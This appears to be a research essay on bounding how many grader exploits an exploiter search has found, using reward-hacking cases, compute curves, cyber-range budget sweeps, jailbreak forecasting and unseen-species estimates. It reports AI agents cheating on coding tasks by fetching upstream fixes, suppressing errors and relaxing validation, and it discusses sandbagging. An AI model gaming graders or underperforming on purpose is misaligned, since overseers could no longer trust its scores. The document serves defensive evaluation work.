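# How to Judge Whether a Fine-Tuned or Scaffolded Exploiter Is Near the True Upper Bound

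## What a search for exploits can bound, and what to fix before it starts

A grader is the rule, test or reward that scores an AI model's behaviour and stands in for what the designer wants. Developers use graders to measure models and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, the grader scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Graders rarely capture everything the designer had in mind. An exploit is an unintended way to score well with the grader or to break a program's security. If a model finds an exploit during training, the training procedure reinforces it just as it would honest work.

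Xiaomi's technical report on its language models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes a typical case. In one coding task, an agent had to fix a bug that broke certain imports on Windows in an old copy of pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. The agent installed a newer release, in which the maintainers had already fixed the bug, and read the fix in its source code. A patch copied this way passes the tests but doesn't show whether the model can repair software.

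To find such openings before training does, a developer can run an exploiter against the grader. An exploiter is a model that the developer has prompted, fine-tuned or scaffolded to search for exploits. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow kind of task. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, feedback and a search procedure. Both are forms of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and both use the search's budget of attempts, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), training compute and engineering time. The developer hopes to anticipate the exploits of a target optimizer, which is a future model or training run.

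The exploiter will eventually stop finding new exploits, which can happen for two reasons that look the same from within the search. The search may have reached saturation, where more effort of every relevant kind would find almost nothing. Or it may have reached a false plateau, where many exploits remain but the exploiter or its set-up has hit a limit.

### Three ceilings

A search for exploits gives only a lower bound on what exists. A failed search doesn't show that there are no exploits, because the exploiter may not have been good enough to find them. Only a complete enumeration or a mathematical proof could rule them out, and when a grader accepts any program as a submission, there is no practical way to enumerate everything that might fool it.

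OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, takes the same view of capability tests in general. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving, and it commits to reassessing as they do. AI Lab Watch's critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that such tests are meant to establish an upper bound. It argues that a developer can get one by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would have yielded. OpenAI mentions no buffer. The objection seems right, but somebody still has to decide how big the buffer should be, and that takes evidence about how close the search came to its limits.

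In an invented example, a developer plans to train its next model on its own suite of automatically graded coding tasks. The developer runs an exploiter on the suite 1,000 times, merges the duplicates, and is left with 18 exploit types, where an exploit type is a group of exploits that one repair would remove.

The 18 most directly bound what this exploiter finds at this budget. Repeating the 1,000 runs would give a somewhat different list, but the difference would be ordinary sampling noise, which the developer can measure.

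A higher ceiling is what the exploiter's model could find with the best elicitation anyone could devise. OpenAI's description of its tests gives some idea of what approaching this ceiling involves: the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, the best scaffolds available, and fine-tuning if outsiders will get the weights. The developer never observes the ceiling itself and can only improve the elicitation and check whether the model finds more exploits.

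The training decision depends on what the stated target optimizer could find, not on either of these. That is often, but not always, the highest of the three, and it may not include the exploits the developer already has, since an exploiter told to cheat may find routes that an ordinary training run would never discover. More runs and better prompts close the gap between this exploiter and its own model's best, but they don't close a gap in ability between that model and its successor.

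### Standing in for a stronger model

Joshua Clymer worked out the logic of this kind of substitution in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. A developer wants to know how much harm an untrusted person or model could do, but cannot just let them try. It replaces them with a "bounding adversary", a tester at least as dangerous as the original. If the bounding adversary fails, the original should fail too, but this inference depends on the tester really being at least as dangerous.

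Clymer describes human-bounding elicitation, in which a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, stands in for people who might prompt, scaffold or fine-tune a model to do harm. Judging the substitution means comparing the two groups' labour and skill. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, each is probably more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research.

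Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses a risk from the model itself, that something it meets in deployment may unlock behaviour the tests never showed, for instance because the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The developer constructs a model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly might, often by fine-tuning on the dangerous task. Clymer finds this kind of elicitation much harder to assess, and several of his worries apply even if the model isn't sandbagging. For example, fine-tuning on human demonstrations falls short when the model's best strategy is one that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. An exploiter trained only on human-written exploits could level off well below what its model can do for the same reason.

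Using one model to stand in for a future, stronger one is a third case, harder than either of Clymer's two kinds. In both of those, the tester has the model that will be deployed, so whatever ability it has is already present. The developer with the coding suite has only a different and probably weaker model, and elicitation can't draw out an ability that training never put in. The developer also can't compare labour and skill with something that doesn't exist yet.

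Clymer also limits his argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. When methods keep improving, he doubts that a developer could build a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". A training run isn't stationary, because the model changes at every step in response to the grader under test. Part of his remedy still applies to training. He advises forecasting improvements and repeating the evaluation as conditions change, and a developer can repeat an exploit search with each new model or training checkpoint.

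The exploiter also has some offsetting advantages. The developer can tell it to cheat, show it the grader's source code, give it examples of old exploits and let it retry the same task many times. Whether this makes up for a difference in ability probably depends on the exploit. It might be enough for finding a leaked answer file, but is much less likely to be enough for an attack that takes ten dependent steps.

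### What to fix before the first run

The developer should first specify the target optimizer and the number of attempts it will make, because "the training run would not find this" has no definite meaning without that number. Xiaomi's training batches had 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 attempts per training step. Suppose the invented suite contains an exploit that a model hits once in 10,000 attempts on average. If attempts are independent and have the same odds, the developer's 1,000 runs have about a 10% chance of hitting it at least once, while a single training step of Xiaomi's size has about a 92% chance. Reinforcement then raises the odds for the next step. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, and few exploit searches will make as many attempts as a run like that.

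Developers also need to choose a measure before they see the results, because the same search can be finished by one measure and far from finished by another. A count of exploit types suits a team that has to repair them one at a time. A developer who worries about severity would rather know the largest gap between score and intent. Once the search finds an exploit that earns full marks for no work, that gap can't get any larger, and the other 17 types add nothing. For training, the chance of an exploit per attempt may matter most, since reinforcement acts only on what the model does.

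The rule for merging duplicates can change a count several times over. *MiMo-V2.6* has a table of five patterns of cheating on repair tasks:

- installing a newer release of the package and reading it
- downloading the corrected file from the project's site
- cloning the project's current repository
- looking up the original fix in the project's discussions
- probing for newer versions to compare

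All five exploits need the internet. Isolating the task's container from the network removes them all, so under the one-repair rule they count as one exploit type. A team that instead blocked package downloads one week and code-hosting sites the next would count at least two. The developer should therefore write down the repair that defines each type, then replay every merged exploit against the repaired suite to check that it no longer works.

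An exploit also has to be real to count. Some apparent exploits are caused by unreliable tests, and Xiaomi screened for these by requiring stable results across eight reruns. To catch wrong solutions that pass, it had a coding agent attempt each task four times and gave all four attempts to a second agent to audit. The auditor first wrote down what a correct solution would require, then judged each attempt and compared its judgement with the score. Passing solutions that it judged incorrect became suspects. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it still relies on a language model's opinion, and Xiaomi says of its security tasks that such judges return different verdicts on the same input. A careful count would include only suspects that someone can show fail a specific requirement.

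The last thing to fix is the stopping rule. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, scales the amount of elicitation with the attacker's sophistication, from little to a great deal. At the most demanding level, evaluators repeat rounds of prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding until they see no more spurious failures and the returns diminish. Ideally, they continue until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement.

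The word "known" is the weak point there because, as the template acknowledges, some actors have reasons to hide their improvements, and a state may own training data the evaluators lack. The template recommends conservative thresholds to compensate. It also separates ordinary underelicitation, where the evaluators didn't do enough, from sandbagging, and assumes without evidence that these two cover every important way of falling short. Either one would produce a false plateau for an exploiter.

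### Xiaomi's stopping rule

Xiaomi used a stricter-sounding rule. Before training, its engineers cleaned the task environments. They deleted build logs, leftover patches and the later history of each code repository, cleared caches that might hold solutions, and cut the containers off from the network. Then they ran what they call a hack agent to look for remaining exploits. They gave it examples from earlier experiments, such as recovering an answer from a cached file or from a preinstalled copy of the project, and it checked these routes and looked for new ones. After each round, the engineers fixed what the agent had found and ran it again. They stopped when it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

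The procedure was clearly worthwhile. The hack agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen during training and that its clean-up did not cover. Later rounds repeatedly exposed further weaknesses, so a team that cleaned up only once, using the first list, would have started training with those weaknesses unfixed. Rerunning the search on the repaired environments also tests the repairs, which a single long search does not do.

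The final zero is much weaker as a bound. It applies only to this agent at this budget, and Xiaomi's account of the hack agent omits both the underlying model and the number of attempts per environment. The starting examples were about leaked solutions, which may have kept the search close to that kind of exploit.

Xiaomi did not treat the zero as final either. It kept auditing during training because it expected that the model might discover shortcuts the screening had missed. The share of attempts it logged as confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout for both models, though 2% of a 25,088-attempt batch would be about 500 attempts per step. It is also hard to judge the hack agent by this share. Xiaomi set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, so training discouraged every exploit the auditors could recognise, and the share omits any they could not. Xiaomi also doesn't break the confirmed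 hacks down by type, so they could come from one overlooked leak or from dozens. "Rerun until nothing turns up" looks like a good rule for deciding when to stop repairing. To say anything about a stronger optimizer, a developer would also need to report how much effort went into the last, empty round and how good the agent was at finding exploits known to be there.

### What developers commit to

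Companies that test for dangerous capabilities must also decide when elicitation is enough, and their published policies give some idea of how well they justify that decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion covers a developer's reasons for thinking that its elicitation is comprehensive enough to match the attackers it has in mind. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five developers 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on another criterion, which covers how later fine-tuning and scaffolding would change the results.

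The 90% from Stelling and colleagues reflects whether a framework contains a commitment and how detailed it is. They say plainly that they do not assess whether the process is any good. OpenAI scored well for describing several elicitation strategies with some expertise. It did not have to show that those strategies had reached a limit, and the company calls its own elicitation a lower bound. Companies may also break their commitments. AI Lab Watch charges that OpenAI ignored a promise, in the previous version of its framework, to test models fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Anthropic's score is out of date because it refers to version 2.2 of the company's policy, and version 3 came out in February 2026.

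### Why so much of the evidence comes from software security

Measuring how often searches stop too early requires many targets with confirmed flaws and an easy way to check each find. Software security has both. OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them crash, has produced tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases, which according to Xiaomi is more than any other security task has.

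A complex C or C++ program has dozens of reachable crashes, so a check must confirm that the agent triggered the right one. One common test accepts an input if it crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one. This test is unreliable when the patch is incomplete or the two versions differ in other ways. Xiaomi instead accepts an input only if the crash matches the reported bug in both type and location, where the location is the topmost function of the project's own code in the crash report. This check is a simple string comparison and gives the same answer every time. There is no comparably simple check for exploits of training graders, which are mostly found inside companies and published a few examples at a time.

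The comparison is weak in three ways. Xiaomi's agents reproduce a bug from a description, which is a different task from finding an unknown flaw. Known vulnerabilities may also appear in a model's training data. Finally, an attacker needs to exploit only one flaw once, whereas training reinforces exploits that the model finds often enough, so a common, simple exploit can matter more than a rare, ingenious one.

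The biggest difference is that a memory error is an error whatever the programmer intended, while an exploit of a grader depends on the designer's intent, which designers seldom write down in full. In a comparison of training methods, Xiaomi's auditors found that models trained without an additional quality grader increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation checks and changed configuration settings specifically for the evaluation. These workarounds all make a pass more likely. Some are plainly exploits and others are just bad code, and two competent reviewers could disagree about which are which. Evidence from software can show how exploiters respond to more effort or better tools, but it is a poorer guide to how many exploits a particular coding suite contains.

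### A saturated search is not a saturated benchmark

"Saturation" already has another meaning in AI evaluation. A benchmark is saturated when several models score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. A benchmark has a known list of questions, so anyone can see when a model has answered them all, but a search for exploits has no such list. The developer with 18 exploit types therefore cannot say what fraction of the total it has found. It can judge this only indirectly, by planting exploits of its own and counting how many the exploiter recovers, or by waiting to see what later models find in the same suite.

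The two kinds of saturation can occur together and mislead a developer. If two exploiters each recover every planted exploit, the planted set is a saturated benchmark, and their equal scores don't show whether one is better at finding harder exploits. Their transcripts may still show some of that difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports an experiment in which language-model judges compared pairs of transcripts of correctly solved questions. Their comparisons predicted performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. A developer who extrapolates from today's exploiters could likewise underestimate a new kind of target optimizer.

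## Whether more compute still finds more exploits

The simplest way to test whether a search has finished is to give it more compute and see whether it finds more exploits. A compute curve plots the number of exploit types found against the compute budget. These curves are easy to misread because steadily falling returns look much like returns that have stopped.

The developer with the coding suite goes back through the log of the 1,000 runs and counts the types found by four points along the way:

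| Runs | Exploit types found | New types since the previous row | New types per 100 added runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 9 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 250 | 12 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 15 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 3 | 0.6 |

On a linear axis, this curve rises steeply and then looks nearly flat, because half the types came from the first eighth of the runs and the last 500 runs added only three. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the budget has the same width, the same four points lie on a straight line. Each doubling found three new types, and there is no sign in the log that the next one won't, but the next three types would take another 1,000 runs, and the three after that another 2,000.

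A training step of Xiaomi's size makes 25,088 attempts, which is between four and five doublings beyond the developer's search. If the trend continued, and if the model in training tried the same things as the exploiter, that step would find about 14 types of exploit that the developer's search did not find.

### Running the sweep

A sweep should cover at least a factor of 100, and the four points above cover a factor of eight. The developer doesn't have to run a separate search at each budget, though. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, applies lower caps to completed runs, so every point on a curve comes from the same model, tasks and transcripts. This works less well if the agent can see its budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for example, agents can check their remaining time and tokens at any time, and an agent that expects five million tokens may spend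 the first half-million differently from one that has only half a million.

If the budget is counted in runs, the developer can also average out the effect of run order. If an exploit type turned up in c of N runs, a random selection of k of those N runs misses it with probability (N − c choose k) / (N choose k). Subtracting this probability from one and summing over all the types gives the expected number of types found in k runs, averaged over every possible order. For example, a type that turned up in just one of 1,000 runs has a 50% chance of being in a random half of them. One log of 1,000 runs therefore gives the whole curve from 1 run to 1,000, but this method can't extend the curve any further. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used the same estimator for the share of problems a model solves.

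A developer should report new types per doubling with an interval, because the counts are small. If new finds arrive like rare independent events, three finds in a doubling are compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 at the 95% level. Pooling the three doublings gives nine finds and a range of 1.4 to 5.7 per doubling. An empty doubling is only weak evidence that more compute has stopped finding exploits. With a true average of three, about one doubling in 20 would find nothing, so a developer who stops at the first empty one will sometimes stop far too early. At that average, two empty doublings in a row would happen only about once in 400 times.

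The budget axis also needs a definition. *Agent in a Bottle* counts an output token as two uncached input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of an uncached one, because they cost different amounts. More importantly, a developer can use tokens on more runs or on longer ones. The curve in the example covers only the number of runs, so it could be flat even if longer runs would still find many more exploits.

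### Why the returns fall off slowly

Let p be the chance that one attempt finds a given exploit. If attempts are independent, k of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of having found it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Expected coverage, the share of all exploits found after k attempts, is the average of this over exploits:

coverage(k) = average over exploits of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance (p) of finding a particular exploit, the chance of having found it is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 1% after 100 attempts and takes 10,000 attempts to reach 63%. After k attempts, a search has found nearly every exploit with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it, so new finds come mostly from exploits with p close to 1/k.

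This explains the straight line in the example. We would expect three new types per doubling if each halving of p contained about three exploits, with three between 1/250 and 1/500, three between 1/500 and 1/1,000, and so on. The line stays straight while there are rarer exploits left to find, and bends soon after k passes 1/p for the rarest one. The earlier part of the line can't be used to predict where it will bend. The trend can't hold for small k either, because the line extended backwards reaches zero types at about 16 runs.

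Brown and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of a set of maths and programming problems. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising across that whole range. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. A formula of the form exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of attempts, fitted most of the curves reasonably well.

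For any single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with k, as the formula above requires. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the negative logarithm of average coverage falls much more slowly, as a power law, k^(−b). This quantity is close to the unsolved share once most problems are solved. The very hard problems explain the slower fall. At any k, almost all problems with p far below 1/k are still unsolved, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, for instance, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

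Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this kind of tail is sufficient for a power law and, under mild assumptions, also necessary. They checked this explanation against Brown's data and against records of repeated attempts to jailbreak AI models, or get past their safety training. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where attacks succeeded on all 159 prompts within the sampling budget. That left no tail of very hard prompts, and the attacks' failure rate fell faster than any power law. This was real saturation, and the researchers were able to recognise it because they had a fixed list of prompts to check against.

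By contrast, an unknown exploit with p of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 runs. Methods that estimate unseen types from how often each known type appeared need assumptions to provide any information about it. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) analyzes a related case, in which a tester makes n attempts at each of many tasks and counts the successes. The counts determine the average success rate for any number of attempts up to n. For a larger number of attempts, k, they generally leave a range of possible rates, and adding more tasks with n attempts each doesn't remove that range. The uncertainty usually comes from tasks with p between 1/k and 1/n, which barely affect the success rate at n attempts but greatly affect it at k.

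Singh and Singh used Brown's public data to ask what 16 attempts per problem could establish about 1,000. The largest failure rate compatible with the counts was 1.5 times the smallest in the best of their four cases and over 2,600 times the smallest in the worst. With 64 attempts per problem, the ranges shrank to about 3% on one maths benchmark and almost nothing on another, so a deeper sample can narrow the range a lot. They also give a cruder bound that uses only the share of tasks with no success. If 40% of tasks show no exploit after 100 attempts each, this bound allows the share still without one after 1,000 attempts to be anything from 0.01% to 40%.

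Forecasters work around this by assuming a shape for the distribution of p, such as the beta distribution that *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to extrapolate to large k. Singh and Singh don't object to this, but they want any such forecast reported alongside the full range the data allow. In one of their cases, a forecast of this kind understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

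### The AI Security Institute's budget sweeps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published the most useful tests of how compute budget affects success on tasks that resemble exploit hunting. The tests vary the length of each attempt. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of private hacking tasks, and the security firm Irregular gave its own agents up to 1,000 turns. These limits were 10 to 50 times the usual ones. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate of AISI's agents by about the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the full limit cost about $10. AISI warns that its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the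 success rates precisely.

AISI found the same pattern on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack in many dependent steps. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step corporate network and a 7-step industrial control system. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no observed plateau, and increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%. On the industrial control system, even the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

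Tasks with many steps also show why more runs can't always replace longer ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the corporate range, The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, each attempt probably had close to no chance of finishing, so more attempts would have helped little. AISI also found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. If exploits follow the same pattern, capped runs will miss the most laborious ones first.

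Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI's cyber time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If a developer's target optimizer is a newer model than the exploiter, the exploiter's gains from added compute may understate what the target would gain.

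The broadest study is by AISI researchers, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside security, with five attempts per task in each of two feedback conditions, and reused AISI's data for two security benchmarks. Their measure of whether a curve is still rising is the gain over the last doubling before the cap, rescaled to a tenfold increase:

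slope at the cap = [score(cap) − score(cap/2)] / log10(2)

They count a slope below one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget as a plateau. The table gives their average gains from the largest typical published budget to their own cap. The last column, calculated here from their figures, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases it covers.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
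|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the budget cap, by McFadyen and colleagues' own slope measure, although they describe the benchmark as having little headroom beyond typical budgets. The gain was only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by less than 50%. Per tenfold increase, the gain is nearly as large as on FrontierMath, though its uncertainty also grows, from ±1.0 to about ±7 points. HealthBench is a much clearer case of little headroom. Every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and gained almost nothing from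 hundreds of times more.

On The Last Ones, a range with 32 known steps, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't get any further. Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the maximum. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the number of steps hadn't been known, the two plateaus would have looked alike.

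Evaluators also need a way to decide when to stop spending. AISI and Irregular suggest watching the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible choice for measuring a model at low cost. It is a poor sign of saturation, because exploits can still be found beyond that budget at a higher cost each, and a training run will make its millions of attempts regardless of the cost per exploit.

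### Why feedback the agent can check seems to matter

AISI attributes the difference between benchmarks to whether an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. Extra compute helps most where it can, because an agent that sees a step fail can try something else, and more tokens let it correct more mistakes. An agent that can't check its work has no good reason to prefer its tenth answer to its first. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

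McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this by comparing agents that learned after each submission whether it was correct with agents that learned only that their answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 with feedback and 13 without. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the difference in final success was not significant, perhaps because agents there can run code and judge their own answers, though agents on SWE-Bench Pro can also run code.

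HealthBench scores stayed flat even when the agent saw its score after every submission, so a score alone isn't enough for improvement. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may depend on medical facts a model either has or lacks, that the language model grader may have reached its limit, or that the scaffold didn't suit the task. With so few benchmarks, checkable feedback is a plausible but not established explanation for the pattern.

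An exploit search on coding tasks should be on the favourable side of this divide, as long as the developer shows the exploiter the grader's score after each submission. Hiding the score could flatten the curve, and there is no good reason to hide it, since the target optimizer will receive a score for every attempt during reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting a large run from a small test

Extreme-value statistics, the theory of the largest values in a sample, can be used to extrapolate beyond the end of the curve. A harmful prompt has some chance, often tiny, of drawing out a given bad behaviour in a single response. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the theory to try to forecast the highest such chance among tens of thousands of prompts after testing only 100 to 1,000.

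Jones and colleagues measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour, including prompts that never produced it in ordinary use, and convert p to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. To forecast for n prompts, they extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability. In extreme value theory, the extremes of large samples approach one of three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail is a straight line on these axes.

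Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest success probability among them by a constant. Suppose the top 1% of prompts each have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of working, and the top 0.1% at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and should shrink by a third again for the top 0.01%, to about 2.7, or 1 in 460. For the top 0.001%, it would be about 1.8, or 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts might well include none that works more than once in 10,000 tries, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts would be expected to include one that works once in 60.

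Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using up to 90,000 prompts to simulate deployment. The forecast of the highest chance was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50.

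The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to reach the tail. Because it relies on just ten values, it is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. Later results are encouraging, but the tests have not been very demanding. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 prompts, but it used 30% of them to forecast the other 70%, which is a short extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the approach beyond language-model behaviour to agents, and trains them so that their worst cases are easier to forecast.

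The developer in the example could treat each task in the suite as a prompt, estimate how often the exploiter cheats on it, and forecast the most exploitable task in a much larger suite. Jones and colleagues could usually read tiny probabilities directly from the model's output probabilities for a fixed sentence, but there is no such shortcut for a long agent run, so the estimates would take a lot of compute. Training also isn't stationary, which violates the main assumption. The forecast covers only behaviour that the tester has already defined and can recognise, so it can indicate how often a known kind of cheating will appear at scale, but not how many unknown kinds there are.

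### How a search can flatten while exploits remain

Context limits are one cause of a false plateau, because a long run eventually produces more text than the model can take in at once. In *Beyond Compaction* (2026), a tight limit of about 50,000 tokens pushed out material the agent still needed, and the agent re-examined code. It still got the tasks right but took up to twice as long, and some of those runs would have failed under a fixed time limit. AISI's sweeps replaced older turns with a summary when the context filled up. An exploiter without something like this may level off at the length of its context window, however large its budget.

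Runs may also end long before they use up their budget. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt once the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended this way, including every attempt on HealthBench. Part of the flat stretch of those curves therefore covers tokens that no agent used. A developer should plot the tokens each run actually used, and check whether an exploiter that stops early finds more when the scaffold prompts it to continue.

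Repeated runs may not use what earlier runs found. If an exploit has a 1 in 10 chance of being found per run, about 100 of the 1,000 runs will find it, and all but the first will be repeats. A common exploit can also hide rarer ones, because a run that ends at its first success never reaches them. The developer can give the exploiter a list of known exploits, or fix them and search again as Xiaomi did, but should then start a new curve, since each fix changes the odds of finding the remaining exploits.

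Using the whole budget on one long run can also fall short. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts has ten-to-one odds against a single attempt, so new attempts add 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. The agents kept improving, and several beat that rate at first, but in results pooled across tasks, every agent was improving more slowly than that by the largest budgets. Past that point, new runs would have been a better use of the extra tokens. In the HealthBench results, longer attempts gained nothing, but dividing the same tokens among ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%.

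The number of exploits found also levels off if nobody recognises the new ones. Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on a set of maths problems from 100 to 10,000, and the share with at least one correct answer rose from 83% to 98%. When they picked one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap between producing a right answer and choosing it. Similarly, if an auditor misses unfamiliar kinds of cheating, the count of exploits would level off at the number the auditor can recognise.

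A sweep can be too narrow to show whether more compute still finds exploits. Extending a budget from 16 to 30 million tokens is less than one doubling, and the example's three doublings rest on nine finds. A wide sweep can also mislead. Brown and colleagues gave each of the eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each competitive programming problem, and none of them solved any. Their curve is flat across four orders of magnitude, yet Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of the same problems. More compute spent on Pythia probably would not have revealed that some of the problems were solvable. That takes a different attacker, which training can produce. OpenAI's purpose-trained GPT-Red beat a prompted GPT-5.5 on both attack success and token use, according to the company's figures in IT Brief UK.

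## Estimating how many exploits are still unfound

A compute curve uses only the total number of exploit types found at each budget. The log of the same search also shows how often each type turned up, which gives some information about what the search missed. If many types turned up only once, the search probably missed others like them, but if every type turned up dozens of times, the search would almost certainly have found any other type that was about as easy to find.

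In the developer's log of 1,000 runs, 4 of the 18 exploit types appeared in exactly one run (f1) and 2 appeared in exactly two (f2). The two standard estimates require only f1, f2 and the number of runs, n.

### The chance that the next run finds something new

The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is f1/n, which is 4/1,000 or 0.4% in the example. If a randomly chosen run had come last, it would have found something new only if it contained a type that no other run found, and at most four of the 1,000 runs do. The next run is in nearly the same position, with 1,000 runs before it instead of 999.

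If each run finds exploit i with probability p_i, the chance that the next run after the first n is the first to find it is p_i(1 − p_i)^n. Summing this over all exploits gives the expected number of new finds in that run. The expected number of exploits found exactly once in n + 1 runs is the sum of (n + 1)·p_i(1 − p_i)^n, because the single find could come in any of the n + 1 runs. Dividing this by n + 1 gives exactly the expected number of new finds, an identity that *Forking* (2026) uses to study overfitting in language models. The developer has only n runs, so f1/n is slightly too high on average.

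Alan Turing devised the estimate while working to break the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

If single finds arrive like rare independent events, a count of four is consistent with a true average between 1.1 and 10.2 at the 95% level, so the chance that a run finds a new type could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. Guarantees that hold for any set of odds are much weaker. For 1,000 runs, the one restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) only places the estimate within 16 percentage points of the truth.

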